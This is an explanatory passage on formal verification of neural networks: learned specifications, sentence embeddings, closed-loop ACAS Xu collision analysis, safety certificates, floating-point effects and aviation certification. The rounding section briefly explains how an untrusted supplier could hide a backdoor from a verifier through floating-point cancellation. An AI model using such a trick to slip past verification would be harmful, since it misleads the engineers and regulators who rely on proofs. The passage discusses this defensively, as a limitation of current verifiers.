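To find the pattern for the digit 1, they run all the training pictures of a 1 through the network. With a threshold of 0.99, a unit must be on if it was on for at least 99% of them, and must be off if it was on for at most 1%. A lower threshold adds more units to the pattern, so fewer pictures follow it:

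| Threshold | Test pictures of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test pictures of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At 0.99, the verifier proved that the network classifies as a 1 every input that follows the pattern. The pattern covers 84% of the test pictures of a 1, compared with 0% for neighbourhoods of the training pictures. The 84% applies only to the digit 1, although the paper's summary gives it as the figure for MNIST. For the other digits, between 71% (for 8) and 82% (for 9) of test pictures follow their digit's 0.99 pattern. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the 0.99 patterns of two digits.

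They then combined patterns with ordinary local robustness, so that a neighbour counts only if it also follows the pattern. They tested this on pictures around which the competition's tools had already found adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they proved the combined property for 3 of 7 pictures at ε = 0.12, ten times the competition's value. They used a threshold of 0.90 and, as in the competition, checked each picture against only one wrong class.

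The network still does not withstand changes of 0.12. Adversarial examples still exist, but the new precondition excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. The result could be useful if software checked every picture for the pattern and treated pictures that don't follow it with caution, but many correct answers, including 16% of the 1s, would then count as unverified.

The pattern of active and inactive units also describes how the network represents a 1, which may differ from what people mean by a 1. If a smudged 7 produced the same pattern, the proof would guarantee that the network labels it a 1. Because the pattern refers to particular units, developers have to find a new pattern whenever they retrain the network.

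### Rules mined from older algorithms

Some networks replace algorithms that engineers have used for years. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, use the older algorithms as a source of rules. They tested their tool, SpecTRA, on Pensieve, a network that picks one of six quality levels (bit rates) for the next four-second piece of a streaming video, based on how much video is already stored and how long recent pieces took to download.

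SpecTRA records what two older algorithms choose in many situations and divides the space of situations into small boxes. It keeps the boxes where it has enough records of both algorithms and where at least one bit rate never occurs. Then it groups nearby boxes with similar choices and draws a larger box around each group. Each larger box becomes a precondition, and the bit rates that either algorithm chose there become its postcondition. For example, if 4 to 5 seconds of video are buffered and the last three downloads were slow, the network must choose one of the two lowest bit rates.

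This produced 30 rules in less than 30 seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues checked them on three sizes of Pensieve, and also counted how often the networks obeyed the rules in recorded test situations:

| Pensieve network | Rules proved | Rules with a counterexample | Timed out | Covered test situations in which the network obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
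| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

The networks therefore break most of the rules on some inputs, but rarely in practice. Some of the violations are real faults. In one, only one chunk of video was buffered and the last download had been slow, but the network chose the highest bit rate, which could make the video stop. One of the older algorithms chose the lowest bit rate in the same situation.

Other violations may be improvements, since developers trained Pensieve to outperform the older algorithms. Even one of those older algorithms obeyed the rules in only 87% of the covered situations, because the larger boxes include situations that differ from the recorded ones. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements.

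SpecTRA's second application shows how an automatic method can produce a poor rule. Aurora is a network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet. SpecTRA found one rule for it, which requires the sending rate to go up or down everywhere in a certain region. The verifier timed out on all three versions of Aurora. But Aurora's output varies continuously with its input, so if it is positive at one point in the region and negative at another, it must be 0 somewhere in between, which leaves the rate unchanged. Only a network that always raises the rate there, or always lowers it, can satisfy the rule, and an engineer would hardly want either.

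### Rules mined from data

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) derives rules from labelled data alone when no older algorithm exists. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by questions such as "is the third input above 0.5?" until the labels within each group are similar. Each final group occupies a box in the input space. The box becomes the precondition, and the most common label in it, or a range around the average value, becomes the postcondition.

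In one task, a network predicts the data traffic at a mobile phone mast from the last four measurements. People had written rules for this task, for example that a steady rise should continue. Jin and colleagues compared these rules and AutoSpec's with measured data. The human rules covered 39% of the test data, by their measure, and were right in about 90% of the cases they covered. AutoSpec's rules covered nearly everything but were right in only 72% of cases. On a combined score that weights coverage and accuracy equally, AutoSpec scored 53% higher.

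For verification, this score is misleading. A network that predicted the traffic perfectly would still violate AutoSpec's rules on 28% of the test data, and an engineer who trusted the rules would spend time trying to fix faults that don't exist. The human rules leave more situations unchecked, but violating one is stronger evidence of a fault. AutoSpec's rules were almost always right in detecting attacks on computer networks, a task with 78 inputs, but in a radio task with 4,096 inputs they were right in only 43% of the cases they covered. Jin and colleagues name high-dimensional inputs as a limitation, so the method is unlikely to work on raw camera images.

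### Can a learned specification be trusted?

With all these methods, the learned specification can itself be wrong, so a proof only moves the problem from one network to another. Jin and colleagues reply that experts also write incorrect and incomplete rules. ACAS Xu property 2 supports this, since people wrote it and 35 of 36 networks violated it harmlessly. However, people can read property 2, see what it requires and argue about it, which they cannot do with a specification network. The boxes from SpecTRA and AutoSpec are also readable if there are only a few inputs.

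Xie and colleagues suggest making the two networks' mistakes as independent as possible by training the specification network on different data and preferably giving it a different design. They also imagine regulators or inspection bodies supplying reference networks. This would at least prevent a manufacturer from choosing a specification network that misses the same signs as its own product.

Two of the papers offer statistical guarantees that are weaker than they look. Cheng and colleagues let γ be the probability that a picture shows the condition but the characterizer misses it, and claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ. Suppose 2% of pictures show a sharp right bend and the characterizer misses half of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although the proof covers only half of the bends.

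Jin and colleagues calculate a lower limit on each rule's accuracy, but they too count errors as a share of all the data. By this definition, a rule that applies to 1% of the data and is always wrong there would be 99% accurate. This helps explain why AutoSpec's rules for the radio task all passed the statistical check despite being wrong in most of the cases they covered. For both papers, the useful measure is the error rate among the inputs a rule applies to.

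What a proof guarantees depends on the specification network's accuracy. Suppose a specification network recognises 99% of real stop signs, and a verifier proves that the car's network brakes whenever the specification network outputs "yes". The car's network can fail only on signs that the specification network misses, so it fails on at most 1% of real stop signs. An ordinary test on the same labelled pictures could have established a similar figure directly. The proof also covers every rare or manipulated picture that the specification network still recognises, which no test can do. It does not protect against a manipulated picture that fools both networks.

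Learned specifications are more reliable for finding faults than for proving that there are none. If the specification network mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the verifier may return the balloon as a counterexample, which a person can dismiss. But if the specification network overlooks a faded stop sign, the verifier returns nothing, so the gap stays hidden.

### Turning sentences into boxes

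Sentences are also hard to describe by formulas, because they have no numeric values, such as pixel brightness, that can be changed slightly. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues list among those of the 2026 competition, checks a small classifier on a region that contains all the variants of a sentence. A separate model first converts each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The region is a box whose bounds for each number are the smallest and largest values among the sentence's variants.

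If each sentence were embedded as only two numbers, three variants might lie at (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). Their box runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second, so it contains the corner (0.3, 0.5), which none of the variants produced. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and many points in the box may not be the embedding of any sentence.

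Counterexamples in this benchmark are therefore hard to interpret. A verifier returns 30 numbers, and no one can directly read off the sentence a user would have to type to produce them. A proof covers only embeddings inside the box, and a new way of asking the same question may have an embedding outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the model that produces the embeddings. If that model gives a harmless sentence and a dangerous one nearly the same numbers, the classifier cannot separate them, however robust it is.

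### How far this is from a large language model

A classifier in safeNLP takes 30 numbers as input and chooses between a few answers. A large language model has billions of learned constants and generates its answer one piece at a time, adding each piece to the input for the next. A property of a whole answer therefore involves hundreds of runs of a network far larger than verifiers can usually handle. The verifier α,β-CROWN supports transformers, the type of network on which most language models are based, so the basic design is not the obstacle.

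The number of possible inputs to a language model is finite, so in principle one could test them all, but in practice there are too many. If each word of a 20-word request has five acceptable choices, the request has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

Even a much faster verifier would need a property to check. For example, the rule that a model must not help anyone build a weapon has a precondition that depends on what the user wants and a postcondition that depends on whether the answer would help. For the steering network, at least the postcondition was a simple limit on a number. A second language model could evaluate both conditions, but it would be a specification network with all the weaknesses described above, and it would be as hard to verify as the first model.

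Some properties of language models can be defined precisely, but they mostly concern the form of the output, such as whether an answer is valid code or leaves out a certain password. The program that selects each piece of text can often enforce these rules by blocking forbidden choices, without any proof about the network.

If people can judge whether individual answers break a rule about meaning, random sampling can be used to estimate how often a model breaks it. If someone draws 3,000 requests at random and finds no violation, they can be 95% confident that the model violates the rule on fewer than 0.1% of requests drawn the same way. This estimate is of little use for users who deliberately search for requests that make the model break the rule.

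Language models can also help to write specifications. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that combines them with program verification to produce specifications for ordinary programs. Verification can show that a drafted specification accurately describes the program, but if the program is faulty, the specification will describe the faulty behavior too. For neural networks, a language model could translate an engineer's sentence into a VNN-LIB query, but writing "and" instead of "or" could lead to a false proof. One easy safeguard is to run the query on a network built to break the rule. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the query is wrong.

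## Does proving a property of the network make the whole system safe?

A system-level property constrains the whole product that contains a network, such as a car or an aircraft. For a car with automatic emergency braking, Seshia and colleagues write the main requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time. In outline, it is

G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, obstacle) > Δ].

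G means "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. While the vehicle moves, its distance to every obstacle must exceed Δ. This requirement is easier to write than a specification of the network that recognises obstacles, because distance can be measured, whereas nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels. It is harder to prove, because whether it holds also depends on the camera, the controller, the brakes, the road and whatever is in front of the car.

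Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and Δ is 2 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 27 metres from a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle is visible to the camera from 40 metres, the car travels 13 metres before it must brake. At 20 pictures per second, it moves one metre between pictures. If the controller brakes fully after a single detection, the network can therefore miss the obstacle in the first 12 pictures without making the car unsafe.

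Conversely, a network that never misses an obstacle does not make the car safe if the controller waits until the last 20 metres to brake, or if the brakes work half as well on a wet road and the car needs 50 metres to stop. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level requirement, but they regard these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples rather than as a specification for the network.

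### Three steps from the network to the program

Cordeiro and colleagues set out what a proof about a whole program would need. Let f be the network. An embedding function e converts real quantities into the numbers that the network takes, and an unembedding function u converts its outputs back. The converted network is u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e, then f, then u. The rest of the program, s, uses the result. The proof then has three parts:

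1. The network f has the network property Ξ.
2. For every network g that has Ξ, the converted network u ∘ g ∘ e has the solution property Φ.
3. For every component h that has Φ, the program s(h) has the program property Ψ.

The car controller that Daggitt and colleagues checked illustrates this. Its network property limits the output for rescaled sensor readings. The solution property expresses the same limit in metres, and a suitable program property is that the car stays on the road. A neural network verifier proves only the network property. Deriving the program property from the solution property requires reasoning about how the car moves, and Vehicle can export the result to Agda for that step.

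Parts 2 and 3 apply to any network with property Ξ, so after retraining a network, developers only have to repeat part 1. If a network lacks Ξ, the program may still be safe, because Ξ may be stronger than Ψ requires. For example, recognising the obstacle in every picture is sufficient for the braking car to be safe, but far from necessary.

Part 2 is difficult because of what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Suppose a program encodes a yes/no input as 0 or 1. The exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such "or" can double the number of cases, so 20 yes/no inputs can give more than a million. Users therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof for this range is still valid, because the range includes both values that can occur. But a counterexample such as x = 0.97 means neither "yes" nor "no", and the property may still hold for every input that can occur.

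The embedding also includes steps such as resizing images. If the finished product resizes them differently than the proof assumes, the network can receive inputs that violate the precondition. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one language, Vehicle, that lets users include the embedding in the specification.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

For ACAS Xu, the obvious system-level property is that the aircraft never collide. Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They analysed the system as a closed loop, in which the aircraft turns as advised and the new positions become the networks' inputs one second later.

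The conditions are as favourable as possible. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft receiving the advice follows it immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder never turns. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

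Bak and Tran first changed the system so that it rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before a network runs. Their coarsest version uses steps of 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. The networks then receive only a limited number of input combinations, so running them on each relevant combination reveals all the advice they can give. This works for networks of any size or design, but only if they have few input variables.

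They then worked backwards from the collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier positions remain, that group of collisions cannot happen in the rounded system. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision.

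The search found such encounters within a minute. Rounding could have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding. The aircraft still collided. They describe four failures:

- A fast intruder came into range and the system advised a turn, but one's own aircraft was slow and a collision followed. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an additional output, "do not turn".
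- An intruder approached from behind while one's own aircraft was already moving away from its path. The system turned the aircraft back into that path.
- A collision occurred even though one's own aircraft was flying at 964.1 feet per second, close to its maximum of 1,200. The aircraft initially had 75 seconds until they lost vertical separation.
- An intruder flying at only 390.1 feet per second caused a collision after 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π. Both numbers mean "directly behind", so Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the collision.

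They did obtain a proof for a smaller range of speeds. In a version of the system with finer rounding, no collision is possible if one's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It covers the rounded system, so it does not show that the original networks are safe at these speeds.

Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of about 17 collisions per batch. For aircraft that started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In the same-altitude simulations, the own aircraft was never faster than 452.3 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision at 881.6 feet per second.

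The simulations drew all speeds and directions uniformly instead of imitating real traffic, so these frequencies are not accident rates. The networks also come from an early prototype. But the second failure shows a weakness in the usual measure of such systems, which compares the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure by preventing many collisions, even if it causes some that would not have happened otherwise.

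### Why the earlier properties allowed this

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks satisfy Property 3, which forbids only the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is oncoming. In the first two failures the system advised turns, so its advice would have satisfied a rule of this kind.

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties also concerns a single decision by a single network. The collisions developed over many decisions, and the system switches to a different network when its previous advice changes. Advice that looks reasonable at one moment can be harmful after earlier turns. An analysis has to include how the aircraft moves to detect this.

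The jump from −π to π is different, because a property of the network could have exposed it by requiring the same advice for both numbers. None of the ten properties compares two runs in this way. Even with such a property added, an engineer would still need a closed-loop analysis to check whether the remaining advice keeps the aircraft apart.

### What closed-loop proofs assume

Closed-loop proofs can succeed when the system is simpler. Bak and Tran report that earlier researchers proved HorizontalCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with smaller networks, safe for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for one's own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. That proof took 227 hours of processor time. The earlier method can also allow for inaccurate sensors, inexact turns and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran leave out. With rounding and backward search, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version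 of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute.

Every proof of this kind relies on a model of the physical system. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the model usually consists of differential equations, which describe how quantities such as position and speed change over time. A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for systems controlled by neural networks. According to Bak and Tran, other tools had analysed the full ACAS Xu loop only for small sets of starting positions. A car with a camera is even harder to analyse, because the model must also describe the image the camera produces in each situation.

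It isn't always necessary to follow the system through every second. A Lyapunov function V gives each state of a system a number, which is 0 at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V, the system approaches the desired state, much as friction drains a pendulum's energy until it hangs still. The requirement for a single step is

for every state x in the region other than the desired one, V(next(x)) < V(x),

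where next(x) is the state one step later. For example, if a controller halves a cart's distance from its target at every step, V can be the distance itself. This turns a claim about unlimited time, which a VNN-LIB query cannot express, into a property of one step, which it can.

Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind for a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. Its developers trained a neural network as the controller and another function as V. They also replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network so that a verifier can process the whole loop as one network. Each property covers the states where V lies between two randomly chosen values. Proving stability for a whole region would require these ranges of V to cover it without gaps. The proof would apply to the small network's approximation of flight, so someone would still have to bound how far a real drone can deviate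 from it.

A safety certificate proves that a system stays out of danger, even if the system never settles. The certificate identifies a set of states in which every state obeys the safety rule and from which the controller never takes the system out. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe forever.

For the braking car, the set could contain every combination of distance d and speed v for which

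d > Δ + v²/16.

The term v²/16 is the stopping distance when the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. In every state in the set, d is greater than Δ, so the car keeps the minimum distance. Under full braking, the distance to a stationary obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the car stays in the set. A verifier still has to prove that the controller brakes early enough to keep the car in the set.

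In cersyve, the competition's benchmark of nine control tasks, a state consists of two to six numbers. Its developers trained networks to serve as certificates and merged each one with the controller, the safety rule and the model of the system, so that a verifier can check both conditions as ordinary inequalities on the output. As with the drone, the result is unreliable if the model is wrong. On the wet road, for example, the true stopping distance is v²/8, so the set above includes states from which the car can no longer stop in time.

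### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers store each number with a limited number of digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows the effect on SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (1 + |x|). With exact numbers, a larger x always gives a larger result. In the usual 32-bit format, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. When the computer adds 1 to the second number, it rounds the sum up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the result too small. A proof that SoftSign always increases with x, though correct for exact numbers, therefore does not hold for the program.

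The rounding error is less than a ten-millionth, which rarely matters unless an output is very close to the limit in the postcondition. Cordeiro and colleagues report two results that show why engineers cannot ignore it. Jia and Rinard devised an algorithm that searches for inputs on which the real program violates a property that a verifier has proved assuming exact arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor that an analysis cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

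Rounding can have a large effect. With exact numbers, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the result is 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. An attacker could deceive a verifier by using such a calculation to switch off part of a network when it runs, even though that part is on in the proof. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this, so the danger is greatest when a network comes from an untrusted supplier.

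The order of operations matters too, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. The ONNX format doesn't record the order, and the same network file can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. One solution would be to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight tools for verifying ordinary software on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, they gave correct answers for 11% and wrong answers for 3%. Rounding to whole numbers avoids some of these problems, but most leading verifiers work with real numbers and would need different methods to handle whole-number arithmetic.

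Rounding also caused problems in VNN-COMP. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions within a fixed tolerance, which could make a true property appear false. For example, the network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) never exceeds 3 for inputs between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.00004, which gives an output of 3.00008. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another had a counterexample to it accepted.

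The 2026 rules reject this input because it lies outside the precondition. They still tolerate small errors in the output, so a tool can submit x = 1 as a counterexample, where the output is exactly 3, and keep its points. A tool that claims to have proved the property also keeps its points, so the organisers sometimes reward contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. They run every counterexample with the same software version, which makes the result reproducible, but acknowledge that a borderline counterexample could fail on a different system.

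### What aviation certifiers ask for

Aviation regulators already have strict rules for ordinary software. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a low rate, because it would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or more than 340,000 years, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

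The rules for neural networks are still provisional. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirements in Issue 02 of the concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, published in 2024. A proposed Issue 03, which covers AI in general, was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote. The FAA, the American regulator, has also published initial guidance. The paper describes AS6983, a joint standard from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, as forthcoming.

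EASA's concept paper asks for several kinds of evidence:

- Requirements-based verification shows that the network meets the written requirements for its task. Developers have to provide it for the trained network and again for the version that runs on the aircraft, where rounding or conversion could have changed its behaviour.
- Evidence of stability and robustness has to cover the whole operational design domain, including rare combinations of conditions.
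- A bound on generalisation limits how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data.

An applicant therefore needs both application-specific and general properties. Proving robustness around a set of test points would not meet the requirement to cover the whole domain, and proving ten selected rules would not cover everything a collision-avoidance system must do. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have so far shown that some networks, such as one that recognises runway signs, fit the existing rules up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. More critical functions need additional methods.

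Levy and Perl propose replacing proof with statistics. A regulator would set an acceptable failure rate, and a tool would estimate the network's actual rate from random changes to its inputs. On ACAS Xu networks, such estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. This result does not show that the method can measure a rate as low as one in a billion. The method also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, and it does not cover changes that an attacker chooses.

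### Agreement with the full advice table

Christensen and colleagues propose a more direct way to meet the requirements when a network replaces a table. They use a "safety net", a design that Damour and colleagues introduced in 2021. Developers run the trained network at every point of the table and list the correct advice for each point the network gets wrong. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the current situation is not on it. The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every point, and developers don't have to choose which properties to check.

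They built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified systems for horizontal and vertical advice:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the list of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
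| Training time | about 77 hours | about 269 hours |

Both systems give advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, and they only need to give it once per second. A better network needs a shorter list, but the guarantee is the same, since even a poor network becomes correct once the list contains all its mistakes.

Christensen and colleagues compare the memory their safety nets use with the 4 GiB or more that they say a purely table-based version of ACAS X needs. This comparison is too favourable, because the tables they compressed were much smaller. HorizontalCAS has about 2.2 million points in total and VerticalCAS about 36.5 million. At one byte of advice per point, plain tables would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets. A more compact list could reduce the VerticalCAS version to an estimated 20 MiB, but the method's main benefit would have to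 come from larger tables. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their sizes are not estimates for a certified system, which for ACAS Xu would have over a billion points per network.

The guarantee also applies only at the table's points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates between neighbouring points. HorizontalCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, on average 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the advice noticeably. Damour and colleagues had instead used verifiers to check whole regions between the points, which gives a stronger guarantee. However, they covered only one pair of speeds and aircraft with no time left until loss of vertical separation, and even this required checking 304,000 regions.

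Even perfect agreement with the table does not prove that the system is safe. If the table's advice leads to a collision in some encounter, the safety net gives the same advice. Bak and Tran examined the networks and not the table, so we cannot tell from the collisions they found whether the networks or the table were at fault. A closed-loop analysis of a safety net could show whether the table's advice causes collisions in the system that actually flies. Because a safety net already rounds its inputs, a backward search adapted to the same grid could analyse the system itself rather than a rounded substitute.
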